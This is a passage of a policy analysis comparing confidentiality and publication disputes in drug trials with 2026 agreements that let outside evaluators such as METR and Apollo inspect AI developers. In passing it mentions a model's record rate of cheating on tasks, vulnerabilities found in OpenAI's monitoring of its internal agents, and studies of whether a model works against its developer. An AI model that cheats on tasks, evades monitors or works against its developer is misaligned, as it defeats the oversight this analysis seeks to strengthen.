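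Someone else should then investigate. An evaluator that caused an incident has the same reason to play it down as a developer would, and an evaluator that depends on the developer for access may hesitate to blame the developer. OpenAI has said it will set clearer rules for outside tests on isolation, stopping and notification. Those rules will probably go into its contracts with evaluators, so they would bind only evaluators that work with OpenAI. SB 53 already allows any member of the public to report a critical safety incident to the state, so an evaluator could report one directly if the incident was serious enough to qualify and the evaluator's access agreement did not prevent it.

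## Who may see trial data and publish it

Drug sponsors have long put confidentiality clauses in trial agreements, and these can stop a researcher from warning people about a danger. In the 1990s, two researchers had public disputes with sponsors over such clauses. Outside reviewers had signed no agreement, but they had trouble getting the data because the sponsor owned it and regulators usually kept their copies confidential.

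### From the clinic to the public

Trial data start in patients' medical records. Staff at each clinic copy the relevant facts onto forms for the sponsor, using a code number instead of the patient's name, and the sponsor's monitors check the forms against the records. After the last measurements, the sponsor closes the database, finds out who received which treatment and runs the analysis. It then writes a clinical study report, which includes the protocol, the analysis plan and detailed tables of results. The report can run to thousands of pages, while a journal article about the same trial may be ten pages long.

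| Material | Who controls it | Who else normally sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Medical records | The clinic | The sponsor's monitors and government inspectors |
| Data on each patient | The sponsor | The FDA, if the sponsor applies for approval |
| Clinical study report | The sponsor | Regulators and, for many newer drugs in Europe, the public |
| The FDA's own review | The FDA | The public, with redactions, once the drug is approved |
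| Journal article | Its authors, often including the sponsor's employees | Anyone with access to the journal |

An investigator who treated 20 of a trial's 2,000 patients can't tell from those 20 how the drug did overall. Only the sponsor has the whole database, so the investigator depends on the sponsor for both the data and permission to publish.

The FDA gets much more trial data than a journal does. A sponsor seeking approval must submit data on each patient, and the original case report forms for those who died or dropped out because of an adverse event. FDA statisticians can rerun the sponsor's analysis and try other ways of handling missing data. The AI Now Institute points out that the agency's conclusions sometimes contradict the company's. The European Medicines Agency has traditionally relied on study reports instead, and began a pilot with patient-level data only in 2022.

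FDA inspectors can also visit a clinic and compare its records with what the sponsor submitted, but the US health department's inspector general estimated in 2007 that the agency had inspected only about 1% of trial sites over the previous several years.

Inspectors' findings don't always reach the people who need them. One Alabama doctor enrolled more than 400 of the about 24,000 patients in a trial of the antibiotic telithromycin (Ketek). FDA inspectors found signs of fraud at the doctor's site, and the doctor later went to prison. But in January 2003 the agency presented the trial to its outside advisers without mentioning these findings, because a criminal investigation was under way. The FDA eventually approved the drug on other evidence.

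Outsiders who want patient-level data usually have to ask the sponsor. Some companies let someone else decide whether to grant these requests. Since 2014, for example, a group at Yale University has ruled on requests for data from Johnson & Johnson's trials.

### Betty Dong and levothyroxine

In 1987 the maker of Synthroid, the leading American brand of the thyroid hormone levothyroxine, hired Betty Dong to compare it with three cheaper versions. Dong was a clinical pharmacist at the University of California, San Francisco. Under the contract, she could not publish the results without the company's written consent.

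Twenty-two women took each of the four products in turn for six weeks. By the end of 1990 Dong's team had concluded that the products were equivalent. It estimated that Americans could save $356 million a year by using the cheaper ones.

Boots, the British company that by then owned Synthroid, spent four years disputing the study's design, conduct and analysis. University investigations found only minor problems. *JAMA* accepted the paper and scheduled it for January 1995, but Boots invoked the contract to block publication. The university's lawyers told the researchers that they would have to defend themselves if the company sued, and Dong withdrew the paper. Meanwhile, Boots staff published their own analysis of the data and reached the opposite conclusion.

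*The Wall Street Journal* reported the dispute in 1996, and the FDA pressured Knoll, which had bought the Synthroid business. Knoll stopped blocking publication, and the paper appeared in April 1997, more than six years after the study ended. The company maintained that it had held back a flawed study that could have put patients at risk. Small differences in levothyroxine dose matter, so the objection deserved an answer. But the company could have raised it in a letter to *JAMA*, where readers could have compared it with the paper.

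### Nancy Olivieri and deferiprone

Nancy Olivieri's case was more urgent because it concerned a possible danger to people in a trial. Olivieri, a blood specialist at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto, was studying deferiprone, a drug that removes iron from the body. Her patients had thalassaemia and needed regular blood transfusions, which leave harmful amounts of iron behind. The Canadian drug company Apotex supported the research, and one contract let it control what she disclosed during the trial and for a year afterwards.

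In 1996 Olivieri concluded that deferiprone was losing its effect in some patients. Apotex disagreed, but the hospital's ethics board told her to change the consent forms to inform patients. Apotex ended the Toronto trials that May and warned of legal action if she disclosed the concern without its permission. She told patients and regulators anyway. The following year she identified a second possible risk, that the drug worsened liver scarring, and in 1998 she published both concerns in *The New England Journal of Medicine*.

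Apotex said that Olivieri had misread the data and that other experts agreed with the company. Later evidence gave Apotex some support. A 2002 study of liver samples found no progression of scarring in long-term users. European regulators approved deferiprone for some patients in 1999, and US regulators did so in 2011.

An independent inquiry commissioned by the Canadian Association of University Teachers nevertheless largely vindicated Olivieri in 2001. It found that she had a duty to inform patients and that neither the hospital nor the university had supported her effectively. The university had been discussing a large donation from Apotex. Patients had to decide whether to keep taking the drug before the scientific question was settled, so their right to a warning did not depend on her being correct.

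### How common the restrictions are

Contracts that let sponsors restrict publication were normal. *Constraints on publication rights in industry-initiated clinical trials* (Gøtzsche, Hróbjartsson and colleagues, 2006) examined 44 industry trials that Danish ethics committees had approved in 1994 and 1995. In 22 of them, the sponsor owned the data or had to approve the manuscript, and the protocols of another 18 contained other constraints. A sponsor could also delay a paper by demanding new analyses, or by saying that it couldn't fund them or that they had to wait for patent protection. None of the published articles mentioned these terms.

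In 2001, after the Dong and Olivieri disputes, leading medical journals jointly told researchers not to accept contracts that restricted their access to data or their right to publish. Gøtzsche and colleagues found similar constraints in protocols from 2004. Their study angered the drug industry. The *BMJ* later reported that the dispute led to a formal accusation of scientific misconduct against the researchers, and that a Danish committee cleared them.

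*Agreements between Industry and Academia on Publication Rights* (Kasenda, von Elm and colleagues, 2016) covered a much larger sample, 647 trials with industry involvement in Switzerland, Germany and Canada. *Are investigators' access to trial data and rights to publish restricted* (Paludan-Müller, Ogden and colleagues, 2021) covered newer trials, again in Denmark.

| Trials approved | Sample | Trials with limits on publication |
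|---|---|---|
| 1994–95, Denmark | 44 industry trials | 40 (91%) |
| 2004, Denmark | 44 industry trials | 41 (93%) |
| 2000–03, three countries | 456 protocols that mentioned a publication agreement | 393 (86%) |
| 2012–13, Denmark | 32 trials fully sponsored by industry | 29 (91%) |

The 86% includes both sponsors with a right to disapprove a paper and sponsors with only a right to review it. Kasenda and colleagues combined the two because many protocols were ambiguously worded, so the figure doesn't show how many sponsors had a veto. Review can be harmless if it has a short deadline and the researchers can ignore the comments. In 31% of the 42 trials in the newer Danish sample, the researchers could not ignore them.

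It is also hard to tell how often these clauses prevented publication. In the three-country study, investigators published 240 of the 393 trials with restrictions (61%) and 28 of the 39 without (72%). With only 39 trials in the second group, chance could explain the gap. A sponsor may also use its rights to change a paper instead of blocking it, and a count of published trials would not reflect that.

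Readers could seldom have known about the terms. The researchers could see the agreements for 268 published trials, and 197 of the articles did not mention them. Another 25 suggested that the authors had been free to publish, but the protocols for 18 of those trials contained restrictions. In the newer Danish sample, none of the 30 trials with limits on publication disclosed them to patients in the consent documents. The Danish researchers had to sign confidentiality agreements to see the trial documents, so they couldn't publish detailed examples.

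### The fight over Tamiflu

Governments stockpiled the flu drug oseltamivir, which Roche sells as Tamiflu, in case of a pandemic. Britain spent about £424 million on it. Governments bought the drug partly because a 2003 article that pooled ten Roche-funded trials reported that it reduced complications such as pneumonia. Journals had published only two of the ten trials in full.

Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence, relied on the pooled article in its 2006 review. In 2009 a Japanese paediatrician, Keiji Hayashi, asked how the reviewers could vouch for trials they had never seen. The Cochrane team, which included Tom Jefferson and Peter Doshi, asked Roche for the unpublished data. Roche replied that another group was already doing a similar analysis, and offered access under a confidentiality agreement that the team would not sign. In December, when the dispute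 became public, Roche promised to release the full study reports.

Roche first sent the reviewers only parts of the trial reports. They obtained about 25,000 more pages from the European Medicines Agency in 2011, and the *BMJ* campaigned for the rest. Roche handed over the full reports, with some redactions, in 2013, about four years after the first request.

The new review, published in April 2014, covered 20 oseltamivir trials. In adults, the drug shortened symptoms from about 7 days to 6.3. The reviewers found no reduction in hospital admissions, and the drug caused vomiting in about one adult in 22 who would not otherwise have done so. The study reports also showed that the evidence on pneumonia was weak, which a reader of the 2003 article could not have discovered. Many trials had counted cases without a standard diagnosis, and in the five trials with a more detailed diagnostic form,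 the drug had no significant effect on pneumonia.

Roche rejected the review's conclusions, saying that the team had left out most of the 77 trials Roche had supplied, as well as evidence from patients outside trials, and that regulators around the world had approved the drug. In 2015 Joanna Dobson and three colleagues published another analysis, funded by Roche, in *The Lancet*. They used patient-level data that the Cochrane team did not have. Counting everyone in the trials, they found that the drug shortened symptoms by 17.8 hours, close to Cochrane's 16.8. But among patients with confirmed flu, 0.6% of those on the drug went into hospital, compared with 1.7% on placebo.

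The two teams disagreed mainly about which patients to count. Dobson's team argued that a flu drug can only help people who have flu. Cochrane's reviewers replied that doctors often prescribe it before they know whether a patient has flu. They added that the drug might affect the antibody tests used to confirm an infection, which would make it hard to compare treated and untreated patients with "confirmed" flu. Access to the data did not end the argument, but it turned a dispute about whether to trust Roche into one about method, which other scientists could judge.

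### Europe opens the study reports

The European Medicines Agency could help the Cochrane team in 2011 because it had recently begun releasing reports on request. In 2007 it had refused to give Danish researchers reports on two anti-obesity drugs, in order to protect the companies' commercial interests. The agency changed its practice after the European Ombudsman, who handles complaints against EU bodies, ruled in 2010 that it had not justified the refusal.

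In October 2014 the European Medicines Agency adopted a policy of publishing the main clinical documents in a company's application, including the study reports, without waiting for a request. The policy applies whether the application is approved, refused or withdrawn. The agency published the first reports two years later.

A company can ask the agency to black out commercially confidential information, which the policy defines as information that is not already public and whose release could undermine the company's legitimate economic interests. The company has to justify each proposed redaction, and the agency decides. Manufacturing details might qualify, but a disappointing result would not qualify just because it could hurt sales, since the policy treats clinical data as generally not confidential. According to the agency, about 0.01% of the pages it published in the first year had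 commercial redactions.

Drug companies went to court over the release of reports under the EU's general law on access to documents. In January 2020 the EU's Court of Justice rejected the argument that such reports should be presumed confidential as a whole.

The agency stopped publishing most new reports in late 2018, while it moved from London to Amsterdam because of Brexit. Except for reports on Covid-19 products, it did not start again until 2023. It has also not begun the policy's planned second stage, which would release patient-level data. Outsiders can therefore compare a protocol with the reported results, but they usually can't rerun the analysis.

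### Publishing the FDA's rejections

When the FDA decides it can't approve a drug in its current form, it sends the sponsor a complete response letter listing the reasons. For years the agency left it to companies to tell the public. In a 2015 study, FDA researchers compared 61 letters with what the companies had announced. According to Life Science Leader's *An Incomplete Response* (2026), a column by Josh Morrison of the advocacy group 1Day Sooner, the press releases reflected only 93 of the agency's 687 reasons, or 14%. Seven of the letters reported higher death rates among treated patients, and only one of those companies mentioned this in its press release.

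The agency changed course in July 2025, but its practice has been unsteady since.

| Date | What the FDA did |
|---|---|
| July 2025 | Published more than 200 letters |
| September 2025 | Published 89 more and promised to release new letters promptly |
| April 2026 | Stopped releasing letters after a petition from an unnamed drug company |
| July 2026 | Confirmed the pause, then posted 14 letters days later |
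| November 2026 | Appeared to have stopped again |

Eglovitch (2025), in *FDA publishes 200 complete response letters in transparency effort*, reported that most letters in the first batch were already public and that all of them concerned drugs the FDA later approved. The 89 letters released in September mattered more because they concerned pending or withdrawn applications. The FDA removes trade secrets, confidential commercial information and personal details from the letters, but leaves in the company's name.

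According to Fierce Biotech's *FDA releases 14 new drug rejection letters* (2026), the unnamed company's lawyers wanted the FDA to give sponsors a larger part in the process and redact all confidential information, but did not ask it to keep every letter secret. Eva Temkin, a lawyer quoted in RAPS's *Expert* (2026), went further and argued that publishing letters about unapproved drugs breaks the FDA's own regulations. The agency has proposed a rule under which it would stop presuming that an application's existence is confidential, and in April its commissioner asked Congress for explicit authority to release the letters' contents.

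Staff time may be as big an obstacle as the law. Former FDA commissioner Scott Gottlieb, who considered publishing the letters, later said the obstacle had been a lack of staff to redact them, not industry objections.

The policy seems to have changed how companies behave. In BioSpace's *FDA's CRL transparency policy is boosting biopharma accountability* (2026), analysts said that companies now have less room to describe a rejection differently from the agency, though redactions and unpublished meeting minutes still hide some of what happened. But companies will expect the public to check their accounts only if they expect the rejection letters to be published. In October 2026, the FDA's *Transparency Makes Modern Regulatory Science Stronger* (2026) put the letters first in its transparency plans. Six weeks later, Liu's *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response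 letter disclosures* (2026) reported the apparent new halt.

### Separate rules for inspection and publication

The FDA had examined the Tamiflu trials long before Cochrane did, and as a result it did not let Roche claim on the American label that the drug prevented complications. But the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention still cited the 2003 article as evidence that the drug prevented them when it advised doctors.

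A regulator can see everything while the public sees very little, so examiner access and public disclosure need separate rules. The access rule must specify which records the examiner can demand, when, and whether it can rerun the analysis. It can cover even trade secrets and patients' records, because the examiner is bound to protect them. The disclosure rule must specify who decides on redactions, on what grounds and by what date. The AI Now Institute recommends rules on how information moves between a regulator, researchers and the public, partly so that an agency's leaders can't use secrecy to avoid scrutiny of their own decisions.

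Europe's policy is a workable model for the second rule, because the company has to justify each redaction and someone else decides whether to allow it. Dong had all the data from the levothyroxine study but still needed the company's consent to publish. An AI evaluator could be in the same position if its contract gives it deep access to a model but lets the developer decide what the evaluator may publish.

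## What AI access agreements let evaluators see and publish

When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it was in much the same position as Betty Dong. It had signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its report before publication. By November the terms had improved. Anthropic had given up any veto over the reports of six METR staff working in its offices, and OpenAI had agreed not to ask Apollo Research for redactions just because a finding was unfavourable. Evaluators were also seeing far more of what happened inside the companies. But developers could still remove evidence from published reports, and Anthropic made extensive redactions to METR's November assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

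### Five agreements compared

The table covers five arrangements from 2026, in the order in which the work began. A dash means that the term is unclear.

| | METR's Frontier Risk Report | METR's GPT-5.6 Sol test | METR's acceleration assessment | Six METR staff at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI | OpenAI | Anthropic | Anthropic | OpenAI |
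| Material seen | Most capable internal models, raw reasoning, answers about use and monitoring | Final checkpoint, a version without safety refusals, raw reasoning | Internal data on training, benchmarks and staffing; interviews | Internal tools and systems | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records; staff |
| Timing | February to March, regardless of releases | June, before general release | August to October | From October | From November |
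| Length | One month | — | 11 weeks | Ongoing | Four months |
| Evaluator's staff | — | — | About 2.5 full-time | 6 | 6 |
| Payment | — | — | No fee; free use of models | — | — |
| Right to publish | Yes, without company approval | Only with OpenAI's approval | Yes, after redaction | Yes, with no veto | Yes, two reports |
| What the developer may redact | Any non-public information | Any non-public information, and conclusions that depend on it | Any non-public information | Certain sensitive information | Confidential information, including evidence |
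| Right to disclose redactions | Yes | — | Yes, and their effect on findings | — | Yes, and their effect on findings |

### OpenAI's approval of the GPT-5.6 Sol report

METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol through an online interface. OpenAI also gave METR a guide to setting up the company's coding software, along with updated answers to a questionnaire METR had written for its Frontier Risk Report. METR could observe the model's behaviour directly, but it depended on OpenAI's answers to learn how the company used and monitored the model.

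METR explains in a footnote that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. But the two had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and METR says the review changed neither its conclusions nor its tone. METR supports this kind of review in principle because it lets developers share technical details safely, though it warned readers not to treat the test as "robust formal oversight".

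The understanding held even though METR reported some bad news, including the model's record rate of cheating. It has not been tested in a harder case, such as a finding that would have stopped the launch. METR concluded that the model fell short of OpenAI's critical threshold for AI self-improvement, so OpenAI had little reason to use its legal rights. Evaluators need written limits on those rights for cases where the developer does have reason to use them.

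### A report on four developers

METR had already obtained better publication terms for its Frontier Risk Report, which covered 16 February to 16 March. It first wrote a private report for each of the four companies. Each company then approved which non-public information about itself METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. METR sent the companies a draft a week before publication, but only to notify them. It made minor corrections and added some information in response to their comments.

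A different weakness of the agreement was that any company could leave without explanation at any point before it approved the use of its information, and METR would not reveal that it had left. Readers can see that four companies stayed to the end, but they can't rule out that another took part and withdrew. Drug sponsors can also leave a trial unpublished, but a trial registry would show that the trial existed.

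METR was unusually open about how its need for good relations with the companies affected the report. It set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions, and mentioned redactions only if it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

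If an evaluator leaves out weak claims only when they are unflattering, its report will make developers look slightly better than the evidence does, even though leaving out weak claims is normally good editing. METR stands by its conclusions and calls the pilot a step towards a repeatable method, but says future assessments need clearer standards for disclosure. It tentatively planned a second round for late 2026.

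### The pledges of September 2026

After the summer's break-ins, the heads of the two leading developers promised much deeper access. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay that September calling on every leading AI company to give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. The evaluators would check whether the company followed its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as finished models. Amodei said Anthropic was committing to this unilaterally. OpenAI's Sam Altman followed with his own promise on 12 September. Charnock and colleagues report that Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft have signalled general support.

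Companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary pledges. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes one pledge as a promise to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. This commitment is weaker than Amodei's or Altman's because a company could arguably keep it by giving an evaluator a few days with a finished model instead of employee-like access.

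Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks. Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR has too few staff, too little independence, and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant with close personal ties to a client would have to withdraw from the audit.

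The objection about authority is hard to answer. Anthropic can end METR's access, which a bank can't do to its government supervisor. The personal ties are a problem too, but an evaluator with no connection to the industry may not know where to look, and METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's February risk report despite those ties.

### Anthropic's terms for METR and others

For a review in October 2025, Anthropic gave METR existing internal documents, written answers to its questions, and interviews with key employees. The arrangement announced on 15 October 2026 goes further by letting METR's evaluators use Anthropic's systems themselves. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic has given six METR staff company equipment and workspace. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that they have nearly the same access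 to tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment team.

Anthropic can't veto the team's reports (Boero, 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*), but it can require the team to redact certain sensitive information. The company says it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. It wants evaluators to study this material and give the public evidence and reasoned conclusions about the risks.

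Other evaluators working with Anthropic have less access and more limited rights to publish. They include SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, and the consulting company Accenture. Anthropic was also in early discussions with several other organisations, including Hugging Face. Anthropic says an evaluator should not own shares in the company it assesses or depend on it financially.

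Accenture may not meet the stricter standard of independence proposed by the AI Evaluator Forum, which wants to exclude evaluators that do other significant business with the developer. In December 2025, Accenture announced a multi-year commercial partnership with Anthropic. Accenture is a very large company, so Anthropic may account for little of its income, but the partnership still gives it a reason to avoid offending Anthropic.

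More access does not guarantee better findings. Irene Solaiman, who leads policy at Hugging Face, said that evaluators also need expertise and tests that others can repeat, according to EconoTimes.

### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the assessment, evaluators may see checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and internal documentation, and may talk to the staff responsible. The evaluators publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

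METR plans two assessments under its agreement. In the first, on alignment, METR will choose its own priorities and experiments within one large training run. METR had reached only a preliminary agreement on the second, which covers monitoring. METR and Redwood Research had already spent three weeks testing OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents and found vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it has patched those that affected systems in use, but METR has not verified this, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). A follow-up assessment could check the patches.

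Apollo will write two reports, one on whether training gave the model a reason to work against its developer, and another on safety tests, internal deployment and whether OpenAI would detect such behaviour. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, even if that evidence supports a conclusion. Apollo can then explain how the redaction affects its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them.

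The agreement also limits when Apollo can publish facts it learns from OpenAI employees. For example, if a researcher tells Apollo that colleagues trained a model on examples meant to replace its alarming reasoning, Apollo can't publish this based on the conversation alone. It must confirm the fact independently, perhaps from OpenAI's records of changes to the training, or get a formal attestation from the company. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits Apollo's conclusions.

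This rule protects OpenAI from reports based on a misunderstanding or office gossip. A formal attestation also commits the company to a statement that might otherwise have come from one junior employee. But some of the most useful facts about a company, such as whether staff routinely ignore an alarm, never appear in its records. OpenAI could decline to confirm such a fact without having to deny it. An FDA inspection report, by contrast, can include what employees told the inspectors, and the company can dispute it afterwards.

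### Has OpenAI kept Altman's pledge?

OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz finds that claim plausible but fears that OpenAI is retreating from the pledge. He also reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable.

The disagreement is partly about what "employee-like" access means. OpenAI gives its assessors some of the resources its own researchers use, depending on what each assessment needs. An assessor who follows a problem from one training run into another may therefore have to ask for more access. But employees don't have access to everything either, so it would be unreasonable to expect that for evaluators.

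Charnock and colleagues define the standard more usefully, as access comparable to that of employees who do similar risk assessments or of senior alignment researchers. Anthropic's terms for METR seem close to this, but OpenAI's don't, because they cover selected checkpoints and one selected run. The agreements OpenAI signed in November don't fulfil Altman's pledge, but the company calls them a first phase, so it could still fulfil the pledge later.

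### How fast is Anthropic's research?

METR's assessment of research acceleration at Anthropic shows most fully what an evaluator can learn from this kind of access and how much of it the public sees. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026, or roughly 28 person-weeks, compared with three for its pilot there in March.

Anthropic gave METR data on each main stage of training, the computing power used, the benchmark scores of internal models, and forecasts for a future model. Mowshowitz quotes METR calling this access "unprecedented". METR also interviewed about 15 employees and saw staffing data and internal surveys. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR still lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models.

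METR checked whether Anthropic's models had improved faster since October 2025 than they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It measured improvement with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one.

| Analysis | Rate of improvement, compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
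| Range under other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

A rate of 1.9 means that one year brings nearly two years of progress at the old pace. METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later improvement, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than those of other developers.

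METR also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. On the simplest reading, if the rate has doubled, AI alone has raised it to about 1.8 times the old rate. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not contributed to the acceleration, but it was much less certain about the 80%. It thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025.

All of this concerns tasks with clear answers, so it may not reflect progress on messier work. Anthropic's models are also approaching the top scores on many of the benchmarks, which makes further improvement hard to measure. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although researchers described "signs of life". According to Brinsa, most of the METR staff on the assessment supported the estimate of about two.

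### What Anthropic removed

METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative for those conclusions. The redacted material included important intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of forecasts and possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other AI developers.

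METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, which shows readers where the gaps are. But some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect. METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgment more than is ideal.

METR found no obvious obstacle that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year. Such an obstacle could be a shortage of computing power for experiments, or a stage of the work that AI can't yet do well. Another expert who thinks METR overlooked one can't check, because the details aren't public. Mowshowitz infers that the benchmark analysis is the only part of its case METR could make in public, and that the unpublished part is stronger.

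Readers of the full report might still disagree. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about how to put it together. But if the evidence is open to interpretation, there is more to gain from letting other experts interpret it.

Anthropic also narrowed the assessment while it was under way, dropping METR's planned check of how the company divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR had not reached any conclusion by then, so Anthropic could not have been reacting to one, but the company presumably knew its own figures. METR disclosed the change, so readers can judge it.

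METR also disclosed that one member of its team had a possible conflict of interest, having turned down a job offer from Anthropic. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies, which gives an evaluator a reason to keep such criticism mild.

### Which redaction terms applied

The terms for the acceleration assessment allowed Anthropic to redact any non-public information. In return, METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted information. The same terms applied when METR reviewed the matching section of Anthropic's August risk report.

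On paper, this right is broader than the one Anthropic announced in October, which covers certain sensitive information. The older wording covers non-public information, which is nearly everything an embedded evaluator learns, so it sets almost no limit. METR started work two months before the announcement and finished two weeks after it, so it had probably agreed to the terms before October's were announced. It is unclear whether the October arrangement changed anything for the last two weeks.

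Jurkovic and colleagues worked under a third set of terms, under which Anthropic could have vetoed their review. They had agreed to these terms before the October announcement and expected different ones in future.

The narrower October wording might not have kept much of the missing evidence in the acceleration assessment, because much of it appears to concern computing power and training information, which Anthropic's announcement names as commercially sensitive. The first reports written entirely under the October terms will show whether the phrase "certain sensitive information" limits what is withheld in practice. Anthropic could ensure that it does by listing the categories the phrase covers.

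### The letter to Parliament

On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, wrote to Anthropic about the redactions. Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026). White broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but declined to give the committee the full report or the missing information.

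White gave the same reason Anthropic had given METR. The letter acknowledged that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off that Anthropic would continue to assess.

Byrne (2026) replied the same day in a letter with the same title, recognising the case for not publishing such material but asking for a copy in confidence by 11 December. Byrne also wrote that Anthropic's reasoning strengthened concerns that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety.

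Anthropic's argument is stronger against publication than against confidential disclosure, because competitors can't use a document they never see. A parliamentary committee could leak the report, however, and it lacks the secure systems and specialist staff of a regulator that handles trade secrets every day. Anthropic could reduce the risk by letting a few members or advisers read the report in a secure room without taking copies.

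The journalist Kelsey Piper has suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and Mowshowitz agrees. Lawmakers could then see the evidence without the company's consent, but they would still need someone who could interpret it.

### Ajeya Cotra's case for open evidence

Six weeks before METR published its assessment, METR staff member Cotra (2026) warned in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* against depending on expert judgment that outsiders can't check. Writing in a personal capacity, Cotra argues that proposals to "verify" and "audit" AI developers assume a more mature science than exists. An accountant can check a company's books against agreed rules, but AI developers don't make standard claims about the risk of losing control of a model, and there is no settled method for testing such claims.

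Cotra points out that a good score on an alignment benchmark may mean only that training taught the model to do well on the benchmark. It is also hard to say with confidence how large the risk could be, even a few months ahead. An evaluator therefore has to combine uncertain evidence into a judgment, and other researchers can't improve on that judgment if they never see the evidence. Cotra thinks the field can't develop proper safety standards unless researchers can see the evidence and improve on each other's judgments.

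However, openness could also increase the danger. If a detailed account of Anthropic's methods helped other companies move faster, there would be less time to make advanced AI safe. This risk is greatest for information about how to train better models, and much smaller for a figure that shows only how fast a model's scores are rising. A redaction rule should treat the two differently and require the developer to explain why a particular figure would help a competitor.

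Open evidence could shift the argument from whether to trust the evaluator to whether its methods are sound, as in the Tamiflu dispute. Where the evidence includes AI research secrets, a second evaluator with the same access could repeat METR's analysis under the same confidentiality rules. This would be less open than Cotra wants, but it would show whether two competent teams reach the same answer from the same evidence.

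### GovAI's design questions

Charnock and colleagues at GovAI set out seven questions that an agreement for embedded assessments has to answer. For every question except escalation, the table compares their recommendations with the terms Anthropic and OpenAI have announced.

| Question | Recommendation | Practice in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What can evaluators examine? | At least the monitoring of internal agents, the agents' permissions, and model alignment | OpenAI's agreements cover alignment and monitoring within a selected scope |
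| How do they gather information? | Through systems, staff and documents, like employees in similar roles | Close to this at Anthropic; more selective at OpenAI |
| How long do they stay? | Continuously | Ongoing for METR at Anthropic; four months for Apollo at OpenAI |
| When do assessments happen? | All the time, with extra investigations after serious incidents | Mostly at times agreed with the developer |
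| What terms govern the work? | Access, security, independence and legal protection, all agreed beforehand | Only partly public |
| What do evaluators publish? | A detailed report at least every quarter, with narrow redactions | Apollo plans two reports; METR will publish its risk assessments |

GovAI's team recommends that evaluators receive any additional information they ask for unless the developer has a specific reason to refuse, which it should share with them. This would give evaluators more power even without a new law. At OpenAI, by contrast, assessors start with a selected set of materials. GovAI's team also wants the developer to publish a response that says which recommendations it will adopt and how, then report on its progress. Readers could then see when a developer had ignored a finding.

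The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in shows why it helps to agree on these terms beforehand. METR and Redwood Research had six days on site at OpenAI. They could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data, and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. With a standing agreement, they could have arrived with knowledge of the systems and the right permissions.

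Developers have reasonable concerns about letting outsiders stay. Evaluators may come across valuable secrets unrelated to their work, or find something that exposes the company to a lawsuit. Supporting them also takes staff time. GovAI's team suggests vetting evaluators, supervising them, keeping them away from unrelated projects, and limiting what they can take off site. It also suggests a standard contract, so that lawyers don't have to draft a new one each time.

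The security concern is real. In 2026 attackers stole a digital key that METR used to access public models, and later probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believes they did not reach sensitive information. The attacks are a better argument for having evaluators work on site, where the developer can keep its secrets on its own machines, than for keeping them out.

### Who pays the evaluators

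METR took no payment from Anthropic for the acceleration assessment, according to Bot Mutiny. Anthropic let it use AI models for free, mostly to analyse data. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million over the previous six months. The money will pay for risk assessments, incident investigations and its other research.

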